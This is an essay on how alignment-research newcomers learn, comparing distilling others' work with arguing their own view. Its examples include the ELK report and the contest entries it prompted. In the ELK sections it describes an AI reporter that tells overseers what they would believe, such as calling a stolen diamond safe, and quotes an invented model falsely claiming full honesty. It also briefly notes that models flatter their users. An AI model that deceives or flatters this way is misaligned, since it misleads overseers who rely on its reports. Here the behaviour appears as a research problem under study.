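# Explaining others' research or arguing your own view: two kinds of writing in alignment research training

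## What is the difference between distilling research and arguing a view of one's own?

AI alignment research tries to make artificial intelligence systems pursue the goals their developers intend, including systems more capable than the people who oversee them. Much of this research appears in forum posts and long online reports, and people who want to join the field soon hear that they should write in public too. Some researchers tell them to explain an existing piece of work more clearly than the original does, while others tell them to state and defend a view of their own from the start.

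In alignment research, distillation means explaining someone else's research more clearly, usually with new examples. *Distillation & Pedagogy* (Raemon, 2020), a reference page on the research site Alignment Forum, defines it more loosely as making a complex subject easier to understand. People can distil informal writing as well as papers. In *Gathering thoughts on Distillation*, a member of the team behind the discussion site LessWrong suggests flagging overlong posts and meandering comment threads for somebody to distil. Here, the word always refers to this kind of writing, not to the unrelated machine-learning technique of training one model, often a smaller one, on the outputs of another.

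Original argument writing states and defends the author's own claim, proposal or objection. "Own" means that the author answers for the claim, even if somebody else thought of it first. Readers can tell the two kinds of writing apart by what would make each fail. An argument fails if its claim is false or its reasons don't support it. A distillation fails if it misreports its source or leaves readers as confused as they were, so it can succeed even when the theory it explains is wrong.

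### Research debt

The best-known case for distillation is Olah and Carter's *Research Debt* (2017), an essay in *Distill*, an online machine-learning journal that specialised in explanation. Programmers take on technical debt when they write software in a way that saves time now but makes more work later. Olah and Carter think research communities do the same with ideas. Every idea takes some effort to get across, which they call interpretive labor, and either the explainer or the audience has to put it in. Research debt accumulates when explainers leave that effort to their audience.

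Olah and Carter list four forms of research debt. Poor exposition means that an important idea has no good explanation, so each learner has to struggle through it alone. Undigested ideas are those for which nobody has yet found the right analogies and language. Bad abstractions and notation persist because a field gets stuck with its first formalism, as when physicists call an object with extra electrons negative. Noise means there are too many papers to read and no easy way to filter them, and they think this is the form experts mostly encounter. Only poor exposition can be fixed just by writing a better explanation. To fix the notation or digest the idea, a writer has to change the idea itself, which matters for where to draw the line between explaining and contributing. Noise is a problem for both kinds of writing, since a distillation is also one more document to read.

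Suppose one person spends *a* hours explaining an idea and each of *N* readers spends *b* hours understanding it. The total is *a* + *bN* hours. Only the time spent understanding grows with the number of readers. Extra hours of explaining reduce the total whenever the hours saved per reader, multiplied by the number of readers, come to more than the extra hours.

Suppose a report takes 12 hours to understand, and a distiller spends 40 hours writing an explanation that cuts this to 7. Without the explanation, 50 readers would spend 600 hours in total. With it, the total including the distiller's time is 40 + 350 = 390 hours, a saving of 210. The explanation makes up for the distiller's time once it has 8 readers. If it saved each reader only half an hour, it would need 80 readers to do so, and with 50 it would take 15 hours more than it saved. Even tiny savings add up for Olah, whose average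 blog post had more than 100,000 readers, according to the essay. Saving each of them one second would save about 28 hours in total.

The problem gets worse when everyone in a group both explains and reads, as is normal in a research field. Suppose, again only for illustration, that ten researchers each spend 10 hours writing up their work and 5 hours understanding each colleague's. Each spends 55 hours in total. In a group of fifty, each would spend 255. Now suppose everyone spends 40 hours on the write-up, and this cuts the reading to 2 hours per colleague. Each person then spends 58 hours in the group of ten, slightly more than before, but only 138 in the group of fifty. Careless explanation is therefore tolerable only in a small field. Olah and Carter add that researchers respond to the load by specialising, and the field fragments.

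How far this supports distillation in practice depends on numbers that nobody in the argument supplies. The sum treats an expert's hour and a beginner's hour as interchangeable. It counts only readers who would otherwise have worked through the original, and leaves out the many who would have skipped it. It also assumes that the explanation is right. And *a* can be very large. *Distilling Research at Scale* (Oderinwale, 2025) reports that each article in *Distill* needed a subject specialist, a visualization expert and a web developer; the journal stopped in 2021, largely because of burnout. Olah and Carter warn that refining an idea can take as much effort and deep understanding as discovering it, so a field can't hand the job to less skilled non-experts. This is a problem for anyone who wants to give the job to newcomers. The distiller also does the extra work that saves readers time and,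 on Olah and Carter's account, gets little credit for it.

### One report, explained and argued with

The difference is easier to see with a single source. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) sets out a problem known in the field as ELK. The Alignment Research Center, a research organisation founded by Christiano, regarded it as central to alignment.

The report describes an imaginary AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system, the predictor, takes the camera footage so far and a possible plan, and predicts what the camera will show if the system carries the plan out. The system then searches for plans whose predicted footage looks good to people. Some of these plans protect the diamond. Others tamper with the camera, or swap the diamond for a fake, and the footage looks just as good. To predict that footage correctly, the predictor must contain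 information about the tampering in some form. The problem is how to extract this information.

An obvious first approach is to add a second output to the predictor, called the reporter, which answers questions in words. The developers train it on scenes simple enough for people to be sure of the right answer and hope that it stays honest on harder ones. But two different reporters would do well in this training. The direct translator converts the predictor's internal state into an answer about what actually happened. The human simulator answers with what a person watching the footage would believe. The two agree on the simple scenes, so the training score can't distinguish them. If the people labelling the scenes make a mistake, the human simulator copies it and scores higher. When a theft is one that no human could detect on camera, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone,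 while the human simulator reports that it is safe.

Christiano and colleagues then use a game in which a "builder" proposes a way of training the reporter and a "breaker" describes a possible situation in which it would go wrong. In one round, the builder has a person operate the vault, try to fool human observers, and label the results, since the operator knows about tricks that the observers miss. The breaker responds by describing a reporter that reasons as well as anyone could using human concepts. It would catch every trick a human operator could think up but miss an attack that relies on physics no human understands.

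Hobbhahn's (2022) distillation of the report, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge (ELK)*, covers the same material. It explains the builder and breaker game and the main strategies, each with its counterexample. It leaves out most of the report's Bayes nets (diagrams of variables and the probabilistic links between them) and adds comparisons of its own, such as likening the human simulator to an adviser who has learned to tell a political leader what the leader wants to hear. Hobbhahn says at the end that he finds the problem promising, but his explanation would still hold if he were wrong about that. It came closest to failing on clarity. One reader got stuck on the account of a strategy called imitative generalization and had to go back to an earlier post on it, and Hobbhahn had already said he wasn't sure he understood that section himself.

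An explainer can also move much further from the original's wording. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI*, written for general readers, invents a conversation to make a point from the report it explains. A person asks a language model whether it is now completely honest, and the model, which is calculating what the person is most likely to believe, answers yes.

An original proposal needs something that neither explanation has, a training strategy the author is prepared to defend. Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, which announced a contest in early 2022, required entrants to specify a strategy that handled all the counterexamples already listed, so that the breaker would have to find a new one. Sam Marks did this by proposing to penalise a reporter whose answers change a lot when the world has changed only a little. Alignment Research Center's *ELK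 prize results* gives the reasoning. Suppose a robber hides the theft of a diamond by raising a screen in front of the camera, with a film of the untouched room playing on it. In a series of attempts the screen goes up in one second, then half a second, then a quarter, until on the tenth attempt it goes up between two camera frames and leaves no trace in the footage. The ninth and tenth attempts are almost the same event, and the direct translator would describe them almost identically, whereas the human simulator would report a missing diamond on the first nine attempts and a safe one on the tenth.

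The counterexample is itself an original argument. To apply the penalty, developers need to measure how much the world has changed, and the natural measure is the change in the predictor's internal state. But suppose the predictor stores its picture of the world as sentences. Inserting the word "not" barely changes a sentence but completely changes what it describes. Even the honest reporter's answers would then change sharply after small changes in the internal state, and a human simulator's answers could easily look smoother. Marks's proposal doesn't rule out such a predictor, so the strategy fails in the game, where a method must work in the worst case. It might still help with real systems.

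The center found that most entries explored approaches it had already considered. These entries were still original arguments in the sense used here, because each entrant proposed a strategy that someone could show to be broken.

### Where one kind shades into the other

Between a bare summary and a new claim lie several other sorts of text, and the writing about ELK includes all of them.

| Kind of text | What the writer adds | Example from the writing on ELK |
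|---|---|---|
| Plain summary | Selection and order | Most of Hobbhahn's text |
| Explanation with new examples | Analogies, cases, an easier route in | The invented conversation in Astral Codex Ten |
| Synthesis of several sources | Grouping and comparison | The Alignment Research Center's sorting of contest entries into families |
| Critique | A reason to think the source wrong or incomplete | The predictor that stores sentences, as an answer to Marks |
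| New claim | A position to defend | Marks's penalty for discontinuous answers |

The kinds of writing in the table can appear in any order. On LessWrong's list of posts about *eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK), "Is ELK enough?" dates from February 2022, and "Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve" followed in May. The field also uses the word "distillation" for more than the top of the table. The posts that Raemon's page collects under that heading include Leon Lang's summaries of an introductory curriculum, but also "Shard Theory in Nine Theses: a Distillation and Critical Appraisal", whose title fits two rows. Synthesis is the hardest to place. When the Alignment Research Center puts a dozen proposals into one family because they "face the same difficulty", it is reporting what other people wrote, but also making a claim about their work that they could dispute.

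Some people in the field think the distinction is artificial. When a call went out for more distillers in alignment, one researcher said he weakly disagreed, because the underlying activities, skills and motives largely overlap. Original researchers also read things, feel confused and eventually feel less confused, though they may never write up how they got there. And someone who studies a result in order to teach it may notice a mistake in it, which is original research. Another reader suspected that the separate category comes from mathematics, where the unit of work is a theorem that may be badly written up but is hard to dispute. Conceptual work on alignment is more like a long-running debate, full of rejoinders and retractions, in which a good clarification is a contribution like any other.

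Olah and Carter give this objection some support, because they hold that good explanations often transform the idea they explain. They compare research to a mountain that each generation climbs to add a few stones at the top. The blogger Drossbucket, responding to their essay in *Research debt, double distilled* (2017), uses the same comparison to defend the distinction, arguing that distillers aren't climbers because they criss-cross the same ground over and over. This difference in daily work seems a fair description of the two ends of the range.

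The objection is strongest as a point about the work that goes into a text. Two people might spend the same month confused by the ELK report in much the same way. If one then publishes an explanation and the other a training strategy, readers will check the explanation against the report and the strategy against every counterexample they can think of. So the distinction still holds between finished texts, though critique and synthesis are real borderline cases. Someone with only that month to spend would still need to know which kind of writing teaches its author faster, which kind the field rewards, and whether explaining other people's ideas takes time away from the writer's own thinking or helps it.

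## What is the case for explaining other people's work first?

The best-known appeal for more distillation in alignment is *Call For Distillers* (April 2022) by John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who works mostly on mathematical theory. He writes that many technical researchers explain their ideas badly or at best passably, and that even those who explain well need a lot of time for it, which delays their results. For example, he had worked out roughly why two ways of defining an abstraction were equivalent, but his post on it came out about two months later because it took so much work to explain. He didn't think the explanation was very good, and he still had no post explaining why the result was interesting.

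This puzzled one reader, who didn't understand how anyone could come up with useful mathematics without already having examples and an intuitive story in mind. Somebody who wanted to hire distillers suggested a reason in the same discussion, where Thomas Kwa asked Wentworth which of his posts most needed distilling. This person could often state the core of an idea in a few sentences, but those sentences were too far from what his readers already knew. He thought "dilution" would be a better name for what they need. Wentworth seems to agree. According to *Subdivisions for Useful Distillations?*, a newcomer's account of asking him for advice, he said that a distillation should often be longer than its source.

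### Two jobs for distillers

Wentworth wants other people to take over some of this work. An independent distiller studies published research and explains it. An adjunct distiller works directly with one researcher or a small team and regularly writes up what they are thinking about and why.

| | Independent distiller | Adjunct distiller |
|---|---|---|
| Value added | Explains the motivation and intended applications; finds new examples; boils an argument down to its main intuitive story; shows how that story fits the applications | Writes explanations, examples and intuitions too; saves the researchers time, so that they can specialise; lets outsiders see how the research is going and why; speeds up the research itself with good examples and explanations |
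| Limiting factor | Skill at inventing examples and finding the intuitive story in a mass of mathematics | Finding a researcher or team to work with |
| Extra skill for the role | Working with little help | Writing decent text quickly and often, without too much perfectionism |
| Wentworth's example | Rob Miles, who makes YouTube videos about technical results and arguments | Mark Xu, who wrote up ideas of Evan Hubinger and Paul Christiano |
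| How to start | Choose some research, distil it, and show the results to a funder | Ask researchers, and tell them what they would gain; distil their public work first, or interview one of them and write that up |

Both kinds of distiller need to come up with intuitive examples while they read or discuss mathematics, find the story behind an argument, and write or draw clearly for a wider audience. They also have to do most of the work of making the research understandable to readers, which spares both researcher and reader much of what Olah and Carter call interpretive labor.

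Wentworth warns that people may need practice before they produce very good distillations. He also notes that Xu seems to have taken up distilling in order to do technical research later, and calls this "a pretty good strategy". Xu co-wrote the ELK report with two others. The call contains little else about how distilling helps the distiller. Its other arguments are about readers, researchers and the speed of the field.

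Oderinwale argued in 2025 that explanation still lags behind the growing volume of research, and that science slows down when people can't understand what others have found. But this doesn't mean that newcomers should write the explanations. One participant in the discussion of the call thought that many aspiring alignment researchers wouldn't be good enough to be very effective and might do more good as distillers. This assumes that explaining is easier than research, which Olah and Carter deny.

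*How to get people to produce more great exposition*, written partly in response to the call, sides with Olah and Carter. It argues that good explanation depends heavily on taste and is hard to learn alone, and that even people who sometimes explain well can't do so reliably, so encouragement and money alone would produce "a bunch of mediocre explanations". The essay recommends adding mentoring and, above all, systematic study of what makes an explanation work. Wentworth broadly agreed. He said his call had been worth writing because it took little effort, but that it hadn't addressed the main bottleneck. By the time the newcomer spoke to him, he was complaining that a growing number of distillations just repeated the original or cut it down to its main points.

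Relieving researchers of explaining their own work also has a drawback. A mathematician in the discussion works in two fields, one that requires thorough explanations and one where incomplete explanations are normal. He said the second sometimes moves faster, but it has gaps in its foundations, and its researchers miss critical points they would have noticed by writing out the details. His main concern was rigour, though in his experience rigour and explanation usually go together. If he is right, researchers who leave all the explaining to an adjunct lose a way of finding mistakes.

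Saving readers time is a reason to have skilled distillers. It is a much weaker reason for beginners to explain before arguing, because a beginner's explanation may not be good enough to save anyone much time. The case for that advice depends mostly on what the beginner learns.

### How explaining may teach the writer

Explaining other people's work might teach the writer in several steps, each of which can reveal something they missed while reading. Psychologists have tested parts of this process in experiments, but the alignment literature mostly offers advice and individual cases.

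The writer starts by choosing a source. One established researcher suggests that people who have become less confused about something write whatever would have helped them earlier, which he considers an excellent project for newcomers to the field. The advice is useful because newcomers often can't tell which research deserves a better explanation, but they do know what has confused them. A chemistry student who was excited by *Call For Distillers* commented underneath it that he or she didn't know where to find research that needed explaining.

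Next, the writer puts the source aside and tries to reproduce the argument. Someone reading the ELK report may accept that training can't distinguish an honest reporter from one that says what people would believe. To explain why, they have to say which scenes get the same answer from both reporters and why the developers train only on those. If they can't, they know what to reread. Wentworth uses the term "illusion of transparency" for the danger of thinking you understand something when you don't, and his remedy is to use that understanding for something.

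Neel Nanda's *How to Become a Mechanistic Interpretability Researcher* (2025) turns this step into an exercise. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what happens inside AI models. Nanda tells beginners to describe each core technique to a language model that has a survey of the field to refer to, ask for feedback, and revise the description until they get it all right. Because models tend to flatter their users, he suggests presenting the description as somebody else's and saying it seems wrong.

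Then the writer invents an example, a skill Wentworth considers among the scarcest. *Deriving Conditional Expected Utility*, a distillation of one of Wentworth's own posts, shows what this involves. The post is about an agent that doesn't know which of many possible worlds it is in and never takes an action when another would do better in all of them. By a well-known result in economics, such an agent acts as if it gave each world *X* a weight P[*X*] and chose the action with the highest weighted total. The distillation explains why, after seeing some evidence, the agent also acts as if it had updated those weights by the rules of probability theory.

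To show this, the distiller imagines someone in Berkeley choosing a restaurant from online reviews. Before looking, the diner draws up a table with a row for every set of reviews they might see and the restaurant they would pick in that case. The value of the whole table is

Σ P[*X*] · u(A(f(*X*)), *X*), summed over all worlds *X*.

Here f(*X*) stands for the reviews the diner would see in world *X*, A gives the restaurant the table lists for those reviews, and u is the quality of the meal. Now take the row for one particular set of reviews, *o*. Changing that row affects only the worlds in which the diner would see *o*, so every other term in the sum stays the same and the diner can ignore it. What remains is

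P[f(*X*) = *o*] · E[u(A(*o*), *X*) | f(*X*) = *o*].

The first factor is the total weight of the worlds in which those reviews appear, and the choice of restaurant doesn't change it. The second is the expected quality of the meal given those reviews, so the best entry for the row is the restaurant where that expected quality is highest.

Suppose there are three worlds, weighted 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the reviews *o* appear only in the last two. In those worlds a sushi restaurant would score 6 and 9, and a Korean one 8 and 5. The sushi restaurant's total is 0.3 × 6 + 0.2 × 9 = 3.6, and the Korean one's is 3.4. Dividing both by 0.5, the total weight of the worlds where *o* appears, gives expected scores of 7.2 and 6.8, so the sushi restaurant scores higher with or without the division. The food in the first world doesn't affect the comparison, because *o* doesn't appear there.

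A writer could copy out the algebra without noticing why most of the terms drop out, but it is much harder to fill in a row of the table without understanding it. One participant in the discussion of the call thought it was better to crowdsource examples than to leave them to a single writer. This might well give readers better examples, but the writer would lose the practice of working them out.

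When a beginner explains someone else's work, the original author can correct the draft. The distiller of Wentworth's post sent him several drafts and talked with him several times, which took about two hours of Wentworth's time. Nanda recommends a quicker version, in which beginners regularly restate in their own words what they think their mentor is saying and ask for corrections. Beginners without a mentor or a willing author have to skip this step, which is the one most likely to catch a mistake that sounds plausible.

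Finally, the writer can see where a reader fails to understand. One commenter on the call proposed sitting next to somebody from the intended audience while they read the text and think aloud. Two explanations of infra-Bayesianism, a highly mathematical theory of learning, show that writers can learn different things from readers' difficulties. A reader of *Infra-Bayesianism Distillation* said that it would have been clearer with more about the framework before the decision rule. The writer replied that the framework was very complicated and that the post was only meant to motivate the basic ideas. He may have learned something about his audience, but apparently not about the theory. In the comments on *Untangling Infrabayesianism*, a reader worked through a proof and suggested a version that seemed to work. The writer replied that he had seen the proof done both ways and had probably been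 mixing them up, which he hadn't noticed before publishing.

### New ways of framing a problem

Jonas Hallgren, another advocate of distillation, argues that it can help researchers make progress as well as pass on what they already know. He says they often make progress by noticing that their problem resembles one somebody else has worked on, and borrowing the approach. Distillation lets them try more of other people's ways of looking at a problem, because they have to read less to reach each one and can see more clearly what it is good for. Re-examining old work can also produce a new way of looking at it.

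In Hallgren's invented example, someone working on infra-Bayesianism is stuck on a problem that resembles ELK. The work on ELK offers seven perspectives, most of which don't help. But one is to watch how much a mathematical description of a network's internals changes, which leads to completely different mathematics from the causal reasoning the researcher had been trying. Hallgren says his examples aren't serious proposals. He also cautions that distillation that re-examines old work usually ends in open questions, which somebody still has to formalise and answer.

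Infra-Bayesianism, a theory about a learner in a world too complicated for any of its hypotheses to describe exactly, grew out of an attempt to explain someone else's work. In *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, Diffractor and Vanessa Kosoy write that Diffractor thought Kosoy's scattered posts on an earlier version were interesting and planned to write them up in one short post. When the two worked through the mathematical details, the earlier version didn't really work. Kosoy then found a more general theory that included the previous ideas as special cases, and the short post became five months of joint research.

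The attempt to explain did lead to new theory here, but under unusual conditions. Diffractor was explaining Kosoy's ideas while working with her, and by their own account Kosoy originated almost all of the ideas and theorems. A newcomer distilling alone might have found the same fault but been unable to repair it, or might have assumed they had misunderstood.

A later comment under the introduction, by someone writing a textbook on the theory, better supports the idea that repeated explanation can change how an expert sees a subject. The comment is about a technique its creators call the Nirvana trick. The theory imagines an adversary who always puts the agent in the worst possible environment. Some of these environments contain a prediction of what the agent will do, and the trick is to promise the agent a huge reward whenever it proves the prediction wrong. The adversary then avoids any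 environment whose prediction would be wrong. This looked at first like a strange hack that happened to work, but according to the comment, it follows directly when the mathematics is in its most elegant form.

Making the theory accessible to others took much longer. LessWrong's *Infra-Bayesianism* page lists a March 2022 job offer for someone to help communicate the theory, and an April 2023 post that explains it in non-technical terms. The original introduction now directs beginners to Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* instead. Gelb first covers the standard theory of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards, and then generalises it using only the simplest objects of the new theory. Gelb leaves the more general ones until the fifth and last part.

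### Where the hours go

People who have distilled research differ a good deal on how much it teaches. The researcher who recommends writing for one's earlier, confused self started learning about alignment with a few months of what he calls "unoriginal pedagogy" and found it a great way to learn. Later, as an active researcher, he spent much of another five months on explanatory writing, and suspected that he had learned more from writing it than anyone would from reading it.

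This is one person's recollection, and he can't say what he would have learned by spending those first months on his own arguments. He also went on to a research career, and people who spent months explaining other people's work and then gave up on the field are less likely to give advice.

The distiller of Wentworth's post had a different experience. The whole job took about three days, but understanding the mathematics took only two to three hours, about a tenth of the time if a working day is eight hours. Even if all of Wentworth's two hours went on conversations that taught the distiller something, the share spent learning rises only to about a fifth. The distiller was dissatisfied at the end, feeling that the original point was fairly obvious and that the explanation used far too many words.

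Most of those three days seem to have gone into explaining the work to readers. Wentworth's two-month delay suggests the same, since he already had the rough mathematics and needed that time to explain it. But the distiller may also have learned something while writing, which the figure leaves out. The finished text includes a section on agents that make many separate decisions, which expands on a comment thread. The distiller also wondered whether Wentworth saw something deep in the mathematics that the distiller had missed. If so, the two to three hours were enough to follow the algebra but not to understand why it mattered.

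The distiller thought explaining other researchers' work would be more valuable than explaining Wentworth's, because Wentworth already writes well by the field's standards, and mentioned that Christiano's posts are famously opaque. Understanding posts like those might take up most of the work, but one case isn't enough to show what share of the time understanding normally takes.

A distillation can also help its writer learn while helping few readers. A commenter on *How to get people to produce more great exposition* said that most distillations he had seen, including many of his own, were "useful as a learning exercise but completely useless for most other people". He was criticizing the push for more distillation, but for a beginner his point is closer to a recommendation, as long as nobody expects the result to have many readers.

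If a beginner explains mainly to learn, it probably makes sense to stop well before a polished post. They can reproduce the argument, invent an example and get a correction in private notes, while most of the later work on wording and presentation is for other people. Nanda asks roughly this much of beginners. His exercises need only a language model or a mentor as audience, and he allows at most a month for the whole stage of learning the basics. He also believes that writing something up can teach its author a lot, but he says this about people's own research projects, which they often don't really understand until they write about them.

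## What is the case for writing your own argument early?

A distiller follows the reasoning of an existing text. The opposite advice is to commit to a claim of your own after very little reading, and to find out what else to read by trying to defend it. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, works this way. His *Learning By Writing* (2022) describes how he goes from never having heard of a topic to holding detailed opinions about it.

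He starts by picking a claim that would be important if true and that he has no concrete reason to reject. He reads the one to three most prominent pieces on each side and talks to a few people who know more. Then, long before he feels qualified, he writes down his view as boldly as he can and defends it. The defence usually fails almost at once, so he lists the weaknesses of his case, picks one subquestion to read about, and revises the claim or switches sides. He repeats this cycle many times. He waits until he can no longer easily find flaws in his draft before showing it to others, first to people he knows and later to experts and the public.

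### From a hypothesis to its opposite

Karnofsky's example is the claim that human life has gradually and consistently got better. He read the relevant parts of Steven Pinker's *The Better Angels of Our Nature* and *Enlightenment Now*, skipping the discussion of why life improved. He then looked for critics of the claim itself and found that most were arguing about how peaceful hunter-gatherers were.

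In his first draft, he wrote that life had improved throughout history, with the best data coming from the last few hundred years. He wrote that some people thought hunter-gatherers had been better off, but that there was no evidence for this and the data showed they were very violent. Even the apes before them seemed to him to fit the trend, since their lives looked horrible. Writing even this much took him real effort.

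Then he argued against himself. All his charts came from books that might be biased. He had only skimmed the critics on violence. And even if hunter-gatherers were violent, other parts of their lives might have been good, as Wikipedia seemed to suggest.

Next he reversed the hypothesis. The new draft said that hunter-gatherers had got some important things right, such as gender relations and mental health, that agriculture had destroyed this, and that humanity had been recovering ever since. He wasn't convinced that the first draft was wrong, but when he feels uneasy arguing for one side, he tries arguing for the other. He says he gets further by noticing how he feels about the best case for each side than by trying to be even-handed from the start.

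To defend the second draft, he had to build the best case he could for hunter-gatherer life, which led him to look into gender relations and violence. He changed his mind about both several times. He concluded that gender relations before agriculture were probably far worse than Wikipedia suggests, though the evidence is far from conclusive. Hunter-gatherer violence was high, as his first draft had said, but violence probably got worse after agriculture began and only later declined. He now thinks both bold drafts were wrong. After settling these points as well as he could, he returned to the original question and checked whether his charts were representative and what had happened in the long period they didn't cover.

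### How a written claim helps

A broad question like "Has life got better?" contains a separate question for each measure of well-being and each period. Ten measures and six periods would make sixty questions, and someone who spent a day on each would read for twelve working weeks before writing anything. Karnofsky thinks many people try to work like this and could go on reading forever. Once he had written that a huge number of charts showed improvement in recent centuries, he could see that studying any one of them closely would hardly affect his claim, but that evidence about hunter-gatherers or a different collection of charts might overturn it. So he rarely reads a book from start to finish. He skips around to find the parts most likely to change his mind, reads those carefully, and stops to rewrite as soon as his view has changed.

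He also finds the results easier to remember. He thinks always having a hypothesis is probably the biggest difference between reading a lot but retaining little and building up views whose reasons he can still recall. He doesn't explain in detail why it should help memory. A plausible reason is that facts are easier to remember when they count for or against a claim. For example, a figure for violent deaths is easier to remember if it ruined an argument than if it was one figure in a list.

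*Write to Think*, a short essay for people who don't yet write, gives another reason. People may not notice a flaw in their logic until they write down their premises, and on the page the mistake stays visible until they fix it. This is an opinion, not a finding, and it also applies to explaining, since a distiller who gets stuck halfway through somebody else's argument has found a gap too. Arguing your own view also helps you choose what to read, whereas the source already determines most of what a distiller reads. This helps most when there is far too much to read on a question. Experiments can test whether people learn more this way than by writing a summary, but Karnofsky offers only his own experience.

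He finds the method exhausting and can't predict when a project will be finished. After reading, he constantly feels that he knows what he thinks, then starts writing and notices at once that he doesn't. He has to keep deciding whether to investigate a difficult point or reword his claim so that he doesn't need to, and after a long investigation he often realises that most of it was unnecessary. About half the time he ends up agreeing with the conventional view anyway. This is less of a loss for a learner, who at least knows the reasons for that view by then. The unpredictable length is a bigger problem for somebody in an eight-week training programme with a report due at the end.

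Defending a claim early may also make it harder to give up. Karnofsky says one of the hard parts is resisting the temptation to stick to his original hypothesis, and he guards against it mainly by switching sides on purpose. A sceptic about AI risk thought it had been important to write out their own doubts, but warned that putting a view into words can lead to rationalising it. One reader of Karnofsky's post worried instead that a very open-minded person would switch sides forever.

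### The advice in alignment

People in alignment often say that newcomers should form an inside view, meaning a view they hold because they can reconstruct the reasons for it themselves. Neel Nanda heard this when he entered the field and almost gave up because of it. In *How I Formed My Own Views About AI Safety*, he recalls believing that he had to work out before graduating whether AI safety was a real problem and which research would help most, although experts disagreed about both. His views became clearer gradually, through three internships, many conversations and then a research job with an experienced mentor. He was still confused about a good deal after more than a year of full-time work.

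He nevertheless recommends an exercise much like Karnofsky's early steps. The learner opens a blank document, sets a timer for an hour, and writes the case that AI safety is the most important problem to work on. If they run out of things to say, they go back over whatever seems confusing or dubious, write down every counterargument they can think of, and repeat.

Nanda gives four reasons for having an inside view. He is least convinced by the obvious one, that it leads to truer beliefs, because he finds it easy enough to identify people who are smarter than he is and have thought about a problem for longer. A field benefits when its members look for mistakes independently, but he wouldn't put more than 5% of his effort into that. He cares more about motivation, since it is hard to work on something one doesn't believe in, and about the quality of research, which depends on many small daily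 decisions.

To illustrate the last point, Nanda imagines ten good researchers who all disagree. A cautious newcomer might give each a 10% chance of being right, but would get much more research done by picking one at random and fully adopting that person's view, even if only one of the ten is correct. The example is a good argument for having some detailed view to work from, but it doesn't show that newcomers must construct that view themselves. Nanda's main method, which he also recommends to people with mentors, is to restate researchers' views and ask for corrections, which is closer to explaining than to arguing.

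In *Concrete Advice for Forming Inside Views on AI Safety*, published in August 2022, Nanda (2022) says that people often wildly overrate inside views, which feel true much more often than they are. He predicts that someone who took a majority vote among five respected researchers, or picked one at random and believed everything they said, would be right more often than the vast majority of people with inside views. He thinks understanding other people's views is much more important than evaluating them, and he advises doing the two separately. His four exercises, each at least five minutes long, include both. In one, the learner summarises something they have just read, which he guesses gives ten times the value for twice the time. In the others, they break a large claim into smaller ones, break one of those down further, and list as many objections to one of them as they can.

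For example, he breaks down the claim that it is valuable to work on reducing the existential risk from artificial general intelligence (AGI), that is, the risk that AI as capable as people across most tasks destroys humanity or its future. The parts are that AGI will probably arrive within fifty years, that by default it would want to cause such a catastrophe, that it would succeed if it tried, and that people can do something now to make this less likely. Each part assumes the ones before it, so the chance that all four are true is

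P(1) · P(2 | 1) · P(3 | 1, 2) · P(4 | 1, 2, 3).

A newcomer who gives each part 80% gets about 41% for the whole. If they then read criticism and lower the second part to 30%, the whole drops to about 15%. The calculation shows the newcomer which part of their case most needs more reading, much as Karnofsky's first draft did for him. It doesn't settle whether the work is worthwhile, because even a small chance of preventing a catastrophe might justify a career.

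Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who replied to Nanda's post, doubted that beginners could build a view this way. He thought the hard part was breaking the claim into the right pieces, and that a beginner's first attempts would be bad and would change. He considered the method better for measuring how detailed a view is, or for extending one that already has a stable structure.

Shah also thought Nanda had missed the main reason for forming an inside view, which is that it makes better research possible. He imagines Bob, a newcomer, asking Alice, an expert, what to work on. She says "robustness", roughly the ability of a neural network to work properly in unfamiliar or hostile conditions. Her answer leaves out most of her reasons. If Bob starts a robustness project right away, he may have a 1% chance of making valuable progress, because he will probably improve some kind of robustness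 she didn't mean. If he thinks the problem through first, he might come to prefer research on stopping AI systems from having large side effects. Alice is more likely to be right about which topic matters more, but Bob may have a 50% chance of making progress on the one he understands. Robustness is then the better choice for him only if progress on it is worth more than fifty times as much.

The percentages are invented, and Shah adds an exception. If Alice is there to mentor Bob, following her research plan may do more good than either project. The argument is therefore strongest for people who intend to work independently. In the exchange that followed, Shah and Nanda largely agreed about aspiring researchers, but Nanda had also been writing for people in less technical jobs, such as policy and operations. Shah had formed his own views by spending months reading and thinking alone, whereas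 Nanda had learned more from doing research and meeting people.

Courses have since assigned this kind of writing as homework. *What is writing to learn?* (Bernardi and Jones, 2024) describes an exercise for students at BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses on AI safety. Students spend 30 to 60 minutes writing half a page to two pages giving their own conclusion on a set topic and their reasons for it. The aim is to learn, so the answer needn't be correct or polished. An hour is enough to take a position and notice some of its weaknesses, but hardly enough to change sides. The exercise suggests asking someone for comments or researching a subquestion afterwards, so the rest of the cycle is up to the student.

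A recent essay, *If you don't feel deeply confused about AGI risk*, draws on individual conversations with about 75 fellows from five research fellowships, mostly in AI governance. Its author came away thinking that a large fraction couldn't explain from first principles why AI is dangerous. The essay recommends Karnofsky's method to them, but also suggests the more demanding exercise of writing their own account of how AI could cause a catastrophe without consulting any references. Getting stuck shows them where they have been relying on other people's assumptions. The exercise skips Karnofsky's initial reading, and skipping it is reasonable for fellows who have already absorbed much of the field's literature.

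The 75 conversations were not a test, and the author doesn't say whether fellows who took the advice did better work. The essay also includes a good reason to doubt the advice. Perhaps people develop an inside view best by doing a lot of research with a good mentor, running experiments and hitting dead ends. The author thinks this is partly true and asks only for more balance.

### Beginners and technical questions

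Karnofsky acknowledges that knowing an area and having practice at investigating can make someone much better at noticing weaknesses in their own case, and a beginner has neither. He also chose a question on which other people had published books, charts and objections, so he could look for the best arguments against his view. On many technical alignment questions, nobody has written those arguments yet.

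A newcomer who wrote down Sam Marks's ELK contest proposal today could look up the counterexample of the predictor that stores sentences. When Marks entered the contest, someone still had to invent it. Listing the proposal's weaknesses therefore required original research, and a beginner who found none would have had little reason to think the proposal was sound. One reader of Karnofsky's post had a similar doubt about using the method on interpretability. The reader vaguely suspected that the field was heading in the wrong direction but lacked the context to judge, and wondered whether a method for forming opinions about existing things would work on unsolved problems.

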